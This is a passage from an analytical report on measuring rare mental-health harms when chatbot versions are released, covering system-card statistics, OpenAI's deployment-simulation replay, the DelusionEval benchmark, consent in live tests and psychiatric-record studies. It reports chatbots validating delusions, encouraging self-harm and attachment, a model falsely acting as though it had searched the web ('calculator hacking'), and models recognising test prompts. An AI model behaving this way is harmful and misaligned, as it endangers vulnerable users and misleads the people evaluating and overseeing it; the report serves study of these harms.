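Later cards mostly follow the logic of a deterioration test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm in two sets of difficult conversations. OpenAI then reviewed its live test and "did not observe an increase in undesirable responses for self-harm". The card doesn't give the number of graded replies. If graders had read 100,000 turns per arm and found five harmful replies in each, OpenAI could have written the same sentence, although the data would have been compatible with a doubling of the harmful reply rate. A live test that small would be weak grounds for setting aside two declines on hard cases, even if those cases are unlike ordinary traffic.

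OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) defines "comparable" as "not statistically significantly different". For its sets of difficult prompts, OpenAI uses McNemar's test, which takes only the prompts that exactly one of the two models failed and checks whether those failures are split between the models more unevenly than chance would produce. The card also reports the share of replies that complied with policy in long conversations with simulated users. The table shows these scores as failure rates.

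| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 18.2% | 2.4% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0% | 0.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.1% | 3.7% | 8.7% |

Failures on emotional reliance rose sevenfold from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.5, but OpenAI reports that the change was not statistically significant. If each conversation had counted once, as a pass or a fail, an increase that large would normally have been significant with about 250 conversations. The test set was therefore probably small, or a few conversations produced most of the failures. OpenAI again observed no increase in harmful replies in its live test, this time for all three subjects.

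The self-harm column shows a different weakness, which comes from comparing each model only with the one before it. GPT-5.5 Instant was only slightly worse than GPT-5.3 Instant, but its failure rate was more than three times that of GPT-5.2 Instant. A margin doesn't prevent this drift by itself: five successive versions that each use up a 10% margin raise the harm rate by 61%. A developer could prevent it by also comparing each candidate with the safest earlier version. (The 99% compliance that OpenAI reported in October 2026 suggests that its newer models have since improved.)

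A significant decline did not always stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant although it did significantly worse than its predecessor on gore and sexual content, and relied on safeguards outside the model, including stricter filters for users it believed to be under 18. That can be a sound decision, but the model's score then no longer measures what users see, so the guardrail should apply to the whole product.

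Other cards describe declines in words. In tests of its voice models, OpenAI called a fall from 0.88 to 0.82 on emotional reliance a "slight regression", although failures rose by half, from 12% to 18%. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card reports safety scores as changes from the previous model and concludes that the two perform similarly. Its *Gemini 3.8 Flash* card comes closer to a fixed rule for child safety, stating that the model "satisfied required launch thresholds" set by experts. Google also had people review the model's apparent declines on automated safety tests, and they judged nearly all of them to be grading errors or not egregious. This review takes severity into account but depends on what the reviewers consider egregious.

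No developer seems to have published a non-inferiority margin for harmful replies in a live test. The cost of grading is a weak excuse for the more common harms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that 0.056% of the model's turns might break the company's harassment policy. At that rate, ruling out a 50% increase would take about 88,000 graded turns per arm, compared with 990,000 for self-harm. For the rarest harms, a developer could at least publish how many turns it graded and how many replies were harmful in each arm, so readers could calculate how large an increase the test might have missed.

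## Can replaying past conversations reveal rare harms before release?

A developer can test a new version of a chatbot on real crisis conversations, without showing it to anyone in a crisis, by having it answer messages that users sent to the old version and then grading the answers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers who reported the self-harm rates in earlier sections, call this deployment simulation. The method correctly predicted the direction of most large changes in OpenAI's models, but it missed a rise of about 150% in replies that encourage emotional reliance.

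### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps.

1. The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the old model's reply and everything after it.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in a setting as close to ChatGPT's as they can make it.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
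4. A language model grades every reply for each known kind of misbehavior, following fixed instructions. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader follows the same instructions on real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the real rates with the forecasts.

Models often recognize conventional test prompts and may behave differently when they do. Replaying real conversations avoids most of this problem. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labeled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of the conversations in each conventional test set.

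OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as harassment, help with self-harm and lying about the results of a web search, using about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast was 15 or 6.7. That error is as large as the 50% margin in the previous section, so a typical forecast can't rule out a 50% rise. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, which was too low by a factor of 21, was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something.

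### Replay against simpler forecasts

Williams and colleagues compared how well replay and OpenAI's existing sets of hard prompts predicted whether a kind of misbehavior would become more or less common. In the 13 cases where the real rate of a content policy breach changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the hard prompts in 7.

The gap is weaker evidence for replay than it looks. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where the old and new models both passed every prompt and the researchers counted the ties as wrong answers. The two methods disagreed in only five cases. Replay was right in all five, which would happen about one time in 32 if each method were equally likely to win. Over all 27 changes, large and small, replay was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times.

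None of the 13 cases concerned self-harm, because its rate never changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The comparison also left out mental health and emotional reliance. The evidence that replay predicts large changes better than hard prompts do therefore comes from hate, extremism, harassment, sexual content and help with crime.

Replay also has to beat the forecast that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one, which requires no testing of the new model. Before looking at GPT-5.4's real rates, the researchers registered a prediction that replay would do better. They scored each forecast by how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were true, then averaged the difference between the two methods' scores over the 20 categories. If neither method were better, each category's difference would be equally likely to favor either one. The researchers therefore recalculated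 the average with the signs of the differences reversed in every possible combination. In 66% of the combinations, the average was at least as favorable to replay as the real one, so the prediction failed.

Replay was more accurate than the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories. On the published rates for GPT-5.4, both had a median error of a factor of about 1.5. The researchers' score gives common misbehavior most of the weight. Presenting made-up facts as true, which GPT-5.4 did in 322 of every 100,000 turns, affected the average about 700 times as much as self-harm did. The failed test is therefore weak evidence about whether replay can predict rates of self-harm.

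Williams and colleagues point out that replay beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times. These changes matter most, but a developer learns which categories changed that much only after release. Until then, it has 20 forecasts and has to guess which of the predicted changes are real.

The forecasts in this test were also revised ones. OpenAI made the replay more realistic after releasing GPT-5.4, and the researchers registered new forecasts before any of them had seen the results. The added realism didn't always make the forecasts more accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) had forecast 46.6 breaches of the harassment policy per 100,000 turns. The more realistic replay forecast 36.5, and the real rate was 63.4.

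### The forecasts closest to vulnerable users

Three of the 20 categories concern people who may be in distress. Emotional reliance covers replies that encourage harmful dependency on the chatbot, mental health covers replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and self-harm covers unsafe help with self-harm or suicide. All rates are harmful replies per 100,000 turns.

| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate (the no-change forecast) | Replay's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
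|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The no-change forecast was closer to the real rate than replay's in all three categories, but this means very little for mental health and self-harm. In each of those two categories, the forecasts differ by 0.4 per 100,000. If the researchers replayed 200,000 turns, about as many as the conversations they had sampled from GPT-5.2's traffic, that would be a difference of less than one harmful reply. Replay's errors in these categories are also small enough to be chance, since its forecast was about one standard error from the real rate for self-harm and about 1.4 for mental health.

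For self-harm, it is fairer to compare two replays, because any error that affects both models equally cancels out. The researchers judged direction this way for that reason. Replay overestimated self-harm for GPT-5.2 too, at 6.2 per 100,000, and the fall from 6.2 to 5.5 matches the direction of the real fall. But replay can be far off for a single model. When the researchers reconstructed a forecast for GPT-5.2 from GPT-5.1's conversations, they got a self-harm rate of 1.3, against a real rate of 5.0.

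Chance can't explain the error in the emotional reliance forecast. Replay forecast a slight fall to 10.6, but the real rate rose to 32.1, two and a half times its old level. The gap between the forecast and the real rate is nearly seven standard errors under the same assumption. The rise amounts to 195,000 extra harmful replies in every billion.

Some of this error came from differences between the replay and the real product. To measure them, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and compared the result with its real rates. They then compared that replay with the one based on GPT-5.2's conversations to measure the effect of the change in conversations. If the replay had matched the product perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for emotional reliance was too low by a factor of three, so changes in what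 users wrote can't account for all of that error. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies through different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed.

The rest of the error may have come from a change in users. The sample of GPT-5.2's conversations ended on 31 January 2026, and the measurement of GPT-5.4 began on 12 March. In between, OpenAI retired GPT-4o, and some of the people attached to it may have moved to GPT-5.4. This is a guess, and it probably can't explain the whole rise. If those people accounted for 0.1% of GPT-5.4's turns, about a fifth of the replies to them would have had to be harmful to explain it all. Rates also drift while the model stays the same. In most categories, they varied more from week to week with one model than they changed when a new model arrived, although OpenAI was also changing ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks.

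Replaying only one reply may also have contributed. In the replay, GPT-5.4 took over conversations whose earlier replies GPT-5.2 had written. If GPT-5.4 is warmer from the first message, users may become more attached as the conversation goes on, and the model's own earlier replies may lead it to go further. The researchers found no meaningful improvement when they replayed several turns, but they describe those experiments as preliminary, and a gain limited to one rare category would be easy to miss.

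OpenAI's other test of long conversations also failed to predict the rise. According to the GPT-5.4 card, the model did better than earlier ones in conversations with simulated users about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. A live test with about 92,000 graded turns per arm would have had 80% power to detect a rise from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000. Because both arms would have had the same mix of users, the test would also have shown whether the model or a change in its users caused the rise.

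A close match between the forecast and the measured rate doesn't guarantee that either is accurate, because the same grader produces both numbers. The false flags described earlier would inflate both, so the two could agree closely even if the real rate were far lower.

OpenAI uses these forecasts mainly to look for signs that a model has become much worse. OpenAI called the method "still experimental" in its GPT-5.5 system card and warned of "sometimes significant biases", but used it again for GPT-5.6.

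### How rare can a new kind of misbehavior be?

The forecasts cover kinds of misbehavior that OpenAI already knows about. Williams and colleagues also registered the prediction that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind in ChatGPT above a certain rate. To calculate that rate, they made three assumptions:

- graders and auditors examine about 700,000 turns after release;
- the audit notices every new kind of misbehavior that occurs at least 10 times among them;
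- there are at most 10 new kinds.

They allowed a 5% chance of missing any of the 10, or 0.5% for each. The threshold is the rate at which a new kind has only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times. Counts of rare events follow the Poisson distribution, so if λ is the expected number of occurrences, the condition is

Σ e^(−λ) λ^k / k! = 0.005, summed over k from 0 to 9

The solution is λ ≈ 20, so the threshold is 20 / 700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000 turns (1 in 35,000). The audit found no new kind of misbehavior in GPT-5.4's real conversations, which fits the prediction.

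The weakest assumption is that auditors always notice something that occurs 10 times in 700,000 turns. If they needed 30 occurrences, the same calculation would give a threshold of 6.6 per 100,000, which is above GPT-5.4's rates for self-harm and mental health. Calculator hacking is the only evidence that the audit can find something new. A replay would have revealed it before GPT-5.1 was released, but it was fairly common, and the researchers ran that audit after the release.

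OpenAI also says that replay can't be expected to measure behavior rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, or 0.5 per 100,000. That limit is lower than the rate above which a new kind of misbehavior should almost certainly come to light, which is 2.9 per 100,000. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 turns, a grader looking for it would find about seven cases in 700,000 turns, but an audit could easily miss all seven if the harm were new.

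A replay of 200,000 turns would have a threshold of 10 per 100,000. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania at the same rate. A new failure that affected only those messages would have to occur in every reply to them to reach the threshold before release. In the larger sample taken after release, it would still have to occur in 29% of those replies.

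### Replaying conversations in which harm occurred

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's traffic, so Williams and colleagues tested a substitute, replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT conversations. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat predictions correctly identified which would misbehave less. WildChat includes only conversations that people agreed to have published, so it probably contains few from people in a crisis.

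Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere instead asked people who had been harmed for their transcripts. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), the study of 19 people with delusions mentioned earlier, recruited participants through a survey and the Human Line Project. It left out transcripts that showed no evidence of delusions. A language model labeled each message for 28 kinds of behavior and agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

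Two researchers read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent, so false flags were common even in these conversations. The chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of the suicidal messages, and encouraged or helped with self-harm after about 10%, or about seven messages. After violent messages, the chatbots encouraged violence in a third of cases according to the paper's summary of its results, but in 17% according to another passage.

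Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, turned these transcripts into a test for other models. They divided the conversations into overlapping stretches of up to 20 messages. For each of 16 chatbot behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion, they looked for stretches in which the original chatbot had shown that behavior often, preferring those that made sense on their own. For the behaviors related to harm, they also required the user to have expressed suicidal or violent intent. Eight researchers then read the candidates and kept up to 50 for each behavior, which left 589 different stretches from 18 people.

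As in OpenAI's method, each model received the real conversation up to a user's message and wrote one reply. A grader scored the reply, and the next test used the original transcript again. The table shows the share of replies with each behavior for some of the models available in spring 2026.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Expressed romantic interest | Helped with self-harm | Discouraged self-harm |
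|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 90.8% | 7.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, replayed | 36.7% | 50.0% | 3.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 21.1% | 0% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 31.1% | 0% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 59.2% | 0% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 71.9% | 7.0% | 37.4% |

The first row is a poor baseline. GPT-4o had written most of the identifiable original replies, yet it endorsed delusions less than half as often when it answered the same messages again. The researchers had picked stretches in which the original chatbot behaved badly, and some of that behavior was due to chance, so it wouldn't recur in a replay. The original users may also have had memory features and instructions that the replay lacked. The replayed GPT-4o is a fairer baseline, and GPT-5.4 still did far better than it.

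Choosing such conversations gives a small test more statistical power. If a model endorses delusions in 20% of replies, detecting a rise to 30% takes about 290 independent replies per model. The DelusionEval replies aren't independent, because the 50 stretches of conversation used to test for endorsing delusions came from 14 people, and the 21 used to test for helping with self-harm came from five. But the main comparisons between models kept the same direction when the researchers left out each person in turn.

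None of the percentages is a rate for ChatGPT or any other product, because the researchers chose people who had been harmed, then the conversations with the most harmful replies. Nobody knows what share of all conversations resemble these. The set would also miss failures specific to a new model, since GPT-4o's failures largely determined which conversations it contains.

A developer could combine the strengths of both methods by sampling flagged messages with known probabilities and having the old and new versions answer each one. At the traffic assumed earlier, ChatGPT receives about 900,000 messages a week that show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the developer sampled 10,000 of them and 10% of replies were harmful, the standard error for each version would be about 0.3 percentage points. Weighting the results as described earlier would give a rate for real traffic. Williams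 and colleagues suggest such weighted sampling as a future improvement. This method would still miss messages that the detector failed to flag.

### How users respond over many turns

Both methods replace one reply without continuing the conversation. The user's next recorded message responds to the original reply, so neither method can show whether a new version would have calmed the person, driven them away or drawn them further into a delusion.

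Conversation length affects the rate of harmful replies even when the model writes only one reply. Moore, Mock and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversations. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41%. After adjusting for how often the chatbot had already shown the same behavior, each extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points. Tests on short conversations therefore probably understate the risk for the heaviest users. The researchers couldn't include the long versions in their public test because they couldn't reliably remove personal details from so much text.

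In the original transcripts, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. These are correlations, and people who were already attached may both have written such messages and stayed longer. But if a chatbot's replies do keep people talking, a new version could change how many risky messages it receives as well as how it answers them.

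A replay could mislead a developer because it keeps the number of crisis messages fixed. In an earlier example, a new version that failed twice as often in crises raised the rate of harmful replies from 5 to 10 per 100,000, and a replay would forecast that 10. If the new version's worse replies also prolong each crisis, so that people send 50% more crisis messages, the real rate will be 15. If its replies instead discourage people from mentioning their crisis, so that they send half as many, the real rate will be 5, the same as the old version's, and a developer who trusted that comparison would conclude that nothing had changed.

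Having the new version write several replies in a row wouldn't solve the problem, because it's unknown what the person would have written in between. Moore, Mock and colleagues found it too difficult to design an experiment that tested models in conversation with real or simulated people, so they didn't run one. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, it noted that measurements on live traffic can capture changes in how users behave with its models. Observing those changes requires letting real people use the new version.

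## What can be learned about harms too rare or too serious to test on users?

Replaying old conversations can show whether a new version writes more harmful replies, but not whether those replies lead anyone to die by suicide or have a first psychotic episode. An ordinary live test can't show that either, because these outcomes are very rare, can take months to develop and seldom appear in the chat. A developer who used them to judge a version would also have to wait for them to happen.

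### Why deaths and psychotic episodes can't decide a live test

The US suicide rate in 2024 was 13.7 per 100,000 people, according to HealthDay's *Age-Adjusted Suicide Rate Increased From 2014 to 2017 and Then Plateaued* (2026). At that rate, an arm of 14,400 users has about a 4% chance of at least one suicide during a seven-day test. Detecting a doubling within a week would take about 9 million users per arm. ChatGPT has enough users for that, but about 24 people in one arm and 47 in the other would have died by the time the test detected the doubling. Detecting a 20% rise would take more than 400 deaths in each arm.

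Suicide researchers have the same problem. *Looking to the Future*, a review of their field, notes that almost all clinical trials have been too small to detect changes in suicide rates. The Dutch trial in *A regional systems intervention for suicide prevention in the Netherlands (SUPREMOCOL)* had to cover a whole province, which had 365 suicides in 2017, to look for a 20% fall. Even suicide attempts, which are far more common, require large trials. The trial in *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* planned to follow 19,500 high-risk outpatients for 18 months to detect a 25% reduction.

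First psychotic episodes are more common than suicides. *Incidence of Schizophrenia and Other Psychoses in England, 1950–2009* pools earlier studies and estimates 31.7 new cases of psychosis per 100,000 people a year. A year-long test could detect a doubling of this rate with about 74,000 users per arm, but developers now replace their models every few months.

A shorter test might end before the harm appears. Østergaard (2026), in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, describes a student with no personal or family history of mental illness who began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania and came to believe that he could predict the stock market and protect Europe from US tariffs, but a seven-day test would have recorded him as a satisfied heavy user.

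The chat may also contain little sign of the harm. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes people who lose sleep and withdraw from others even though nothing in the chat is overtly unsafe. Someone who enters hospital or dies stops sending messages, but so does someone who switches to another chatbot. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. That policy leaves the company with little chance of learning what happened to those users.

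### Should a test include people in crisis?

If a developer gave a new version to 1% of 900 million weekly users, about 13,500 of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent that week, at OpenAI's October 2025 rates. Accepting the terms of service, perhaps years earlier, is hardly consent to try an unproven version while suicidal, and a person in crisis may be unable to weigh the risk. A bad reply could contribute to a death, while the benefits of the test go mostly to the company and to later users.

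People object to such experiments even when the stakes are lower. In 2014, Facebook drew wide criticism for a study that altered the emotional tone of almost 700,000 users' news feeds without asking them. A chatbot developer can learn a good deal before exposing any users to possible harm. Researchers can write the messages themselves, as in a study of prompts with psychotic content summarized in Psychiatric News' *chatgpt unwittingly reinforces users psychotic ideations*. Every version of ChatGPT tested in that study gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies at a rate the researchers considered unacceptable.

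The best argument for including people in crisis is that, if the version passes, about 1.35 million people with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent will use it in its first week. If the test leaves them out, nobody will have checked how it responds to them in real conversations. Excluding them protects them only if the developer also keeps the version away from them after release. Drug trials long excluded pregnant women, so doctors still prescribe many drugs to them with little evidence about the risks.

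The old version may also be the more dangerous one. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory replies in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. Keeping people in crisis on GPT-4o for their protection would therefore have exposed them to more unsatisfactory replies.

Some developers send sensitive conversations to a model they trust more, as OpenAI said in October 2025 it was doing. This protects people only after they write something a detector recognizes, and until then they get the untested version's replies. If the detector missed a tenth of the 1.35 million, 135,000 people a week would stay with the untested version, probably those who hint at their intentions instead of stating them. The trusted model will also need to be replaced eventually, and the developer will then have to decide whether to test its replacement on people in crisis.

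The case for including suicidal users in a live test seems stronger when the version has already passed replay and scripted tests and the developer intends to release it to everyone. A test on 1% of users then exposes a hundredth as many people each week as the release would. The case is much weaker for a version designed to make people chat more, because it offers suicidal users no benefit to weigh against the risk.

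### Safeguards from clinical trials

Many large clinical trials have an independent monitoring board of outside clinicians and statisticians, who see the results for each arm while the trial runs and can recommend stopping it. A chatbot developer could give such a board the number of harmful replies in each arm and the worst transcripts. Board members, unlike the OpenAI staff who approved the April 2025 update, would have no stake in the launch date. But in medicine the board usually advises and the sponsor decides, so a developer would have to promise in advance to follow the board's advice or publish its reasons for rejecting it.

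The board also needs stopping rules that the developer can't adjust once results arrive. The statistical methods for repeated checks suit harmful replies in general, but a simple count is easier to apply to the most serious ones, such as those encouraging suicide. Suppose the old version is expected to give one such reply during the whole test, and the board stops the test when the new version gives its fourth. An equally safe version would trigger the rule 2% of the time, a version twice as bad 14% of the time, and a version ten times as bad 99% of the time. The board should still read each of these replies as soon as graders find it, because one transcript can reveal a serious fault before the count reaches four.

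Consent is hard to arrange for tests in sensitive conversations. A developer could ask all users, at a calm moment, whether they would accept new versions in such conversations, and let them withdraw at any time. But the people who agree may differ from those who refuse, and someone who agreed may feel differently once a crisis begins. US rules for emergency medicine allow some trials on patients who can't consent if the condition is life-threatening, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, the patients could benefit directly, and the researchers have consulted the community beforehand. A version built to respond better in a crisis might meet a similar standard, but a general upgrade that happens to reach suicidal users would not.

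People with suicidal thoughts can also agree to take part in online trials. *The effectiveness of a web-based self-help intervention to reduce suicidal thoughts* describes a Dutch trial for people with mild to moderate suicidal thoughts. A medical ethics committee approved the trial, which planned to recruit 260 people and offer half of them the program immediately and the rest after six weeks. *Effectiveness of a Web-Based Self-Help Program for Suicidal Thinking* describes an Australian trial that aimed to recruit 570.

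Both could be small because they measured suicidal thoughts, which change in far more people than die by suicide. For the same reason, suicidal thoughts are a weak substitute for deaths. The Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *Suicidal Thoughts and Suicide Attempts* reports that 14.3 million people in the US had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024 and 49,246 died by suicide in 2023, or about one death for every 290 people with such thoughts. A chatbot version could ease suicidal thoughts in many people and still make a few people more likely to die.

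### Reports from users and their families

After release, people who believe that a chatbot harmed them can report it. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analyzed responses to an online form that the Human Line Project ran from August 2025 to February 2026. After removing duplicates and responses with too little detail, they had 185 reports, 95 from the affected people and 90 from relatives, partners and others who knew them. Two clinicians coded each report, and a third rater settled disagreements.

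The clinicians judged that 102 reports described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Four reports described a death by suicide. Thirteen of the affected people were under 18. The coding was uncertain, since the two clinicians initially agreed in only 71% of reports on whether delusions were present.

The reports can't give a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many people had similar experiences and never found the form, or how many used chatbots just as heavily and came to no harm. About 68% of the reports involved ChatGPT, but that doesn't mean it is more dangerous than its rivals, because it also has more users. The form also had no comparison group, and everyone who filled it in already suspected the chatbot.

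In most of the 86 reports with a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI released its sycophantic update and extended ChatGPT's memory in April, though they also mention growing use as an explanation. The reporting form may account for some of the pattern, since it opened in August and people are more likely to report recent events.

Reports from relatives and partners described a loss of insight, meaning that the person didn't recognize the beliefs as false, 38 percentage points more often than reports from the affected people did. Those who wrote about others may have seen more severe cases, but people in the middle of a delusion are also unlikely to report one. A developer that asks only its users about harm in a live test will therefore tend to miss those who have lost touch with reality.

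### Psychiatric records in Denmark and the United States

Medical records don't depend on people coming forward. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a study, published in Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica, of nearly 54,000 patients in the psychiatric services of one Danish region. Østergaard and two colleagues searched more than 10 million clinical notes from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients, including 11 with delusions, six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and five with eating disorders. Another 32 patients appeared to have used chatbots constructively, such as for company or to understand their symptoms.

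The 38 patients are 0.07% of everyone in the study and 30% of those whose notes mention a chatbot, but neither figure is the risk of using one. Many of the 54,000 may never have used a chatbot, and staff who mentioned one probably did so because something about its use seemed important. Calculating the risk requires the number of patients who used chatbots, which is unknown. Surveys of the general public and of chatbot users suggest that 25% to 50% of people use them for mental health, according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, which adds that estimates for patients are largely absent. If those percentages applied to the Danish patients, the 38 would be between 0.14% and 0.28% of users.

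Even those rates would probably be too low, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg" and attributes part of their rise over time to greater awareness among staff. The study also can't show how these patients would have fared without a chatbot, and it is not presented as proof of cause.

Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee made a similar search and published the results in JAMA Psychiatry on 7 October 2026. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that 28 of 215,712 mental health patients (0.013%) had psychosis linked to chatbot use between December 2022 and April 2026. According to the researchers' summary, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, three raters read the notes of patients with psychosis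 whose records mentioned AI, then sorted 73 patients into three groups. Лищук (2026), in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*, gives the share of each group in a first psychotic episode.

| Patients with psychosis whose records mention AI | Number | In a first episode |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use linked to the psychosis | 28 | 60.7% |
| Neutral chatbot use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 17.6% |
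| Delusions about AI, with no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 28.5% |

The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and brought on new ones in three. The researchers conclude that people in the early stages of psychosis may be especially vulnerable.

Age could explain much of the difference in first episodes, because the patients with chatbot-linked psychosis were younger than the others. In *Diagnosed Incidence of Non-Affective Psychotic Disorders Amongst Adolescents in British Columbia*, the yearly rate of new diagnoses among males rose from 46 per 100,000 at age 13 to 274 at age 18. According to Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*, people aged 18 to 21 are in the peak years for a first episode and are also especially likely to ask AI for mental health advice. Another possible explanation is that clinicians ask more about recent habits when a patient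 becomes psychotic for the first time.

The comparison groups leave out the most useful patients, those with psychosis who used chatbots but whose records don't mention it. The records also don't show how many patients used chatbots and stayed well. Of the 28 cases, 24 came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, compared with about 16 if cases had been spread evenly over the study period. But the number of people using ChatGPT also grew, so the excess doesn't establish that GPT-4o was worse than earlier models.

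Clinicians' impressions conflict. The Vanderbilt team began its search after seeing more patients with delusions about AI. John Torous, a Boston psychiatrist who specializes in psychosis, said in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that he had expected a wave of such patients but it never came. He warns that press accounts may leave out a family history of schizophrenia, or weeks of sleepless nights and isolation that could bring on psychosis on their own. These impressions cannot be checked against each other unless hospitals ask every patient they admit a standard question about chatbot use.

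### What drug safety monitoring can teach

Drug trials are usually too small to reveal rare side effects, so regulators keep collecting evidence after approval. Doctors and patients report suspected reactions, and US manufacturers must report serious unexpected ones within 15 days. None of them has to prove that the drug was responsible. Regulators look through the reports for signals, which are patterns strong enough to justify a proper study.

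Analysts can look for signs that a drug causes a reaction without knowing how many people take it. They compare the share of reports about the drug that mention the reaction with the same share for other drugs. Suppose a regulator received 200 reports about one chatbot, 40 of them about delusions, and 1,000 about other chatbots, 50 of them about delusions. The shares are 20% and 5%, a ratio of four. News coverage could produce such a ratio by prompting people to report delusions after using that chatbot. And if every chatbot encouraged delusions equally, the ratio would be one and the method would not detect the harm.

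Case reports are most convincing when a reaction almost never happens without the suspected cause, but psychosis is too common for that. If ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users developed psychosis at the English rate, about 285,000 of them would have a first episode each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it caused another 1,000, the total would rise by 0.35%, too little for any count of cases to detect. Case reports would accumulate whether or not chatbots cause psychosis, and a few hundred of them reveal little about how often chatbots cause it.

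Harms from chatbots are easier to study than harms from drugs in one respect, because the conversation is recorded. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could talk to her dead brother through GPT-4o. Her doctors obtained the logs and found that the idea first arose during one long night of use, when the chatbot told her, "You're not crazy." She had also just worked a 36-hour shift and was taking stimulants, so the logs can't show that the chatbot alone caused her psychosis, but they show what it wrote and when, which a developer could use to correct the fault.

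A monitoring system for chatbots would need several things that only developers can supply. It would need the number of people who used each version each week, by age group and country, because report counts mean little without it. Each reported conversation should also include the exact model version, system prompt and memory settings, because OpenAI can change all of these without users noticing. Relatives and doctors need a way to report harms, because affected people often lack insight into their condition. Developers would have to pass reports of deaths and hospital admissions to an outside body within a fixed time, and keep the relevant logs for investigators to read with the user's or family's permission. Psychiatric Times (2025) published a complaint that the companies "do not carefully surveil or transparently report adverse consequences".

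Registers of news stories are no substitute. The AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, lists the Danish study under the title *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026). The entry, partly written by AI, states that chatbot use has "directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". The researchers had said that their study did not document a direct causal relationship.

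Once reports suggest a harm, researchers can study people who already have the condition instead of waiting for cases to occur among users. Suppose 10% of young adults use chatbots heavily, and heavy use doubles the odds of a first psychotic episode. A study comparing about 280 patients in a first episode with 280 similar people who are well would have 80% power to detect this. For the same power, a live test of a version that doubled the rate among all its users would need 74,000 users per arm for a year. One region can supply enough patients. *Association of Environment With the Risk of Developing Psychotic Disorders* identified 631 people with new psychotic disorders in the east of England.

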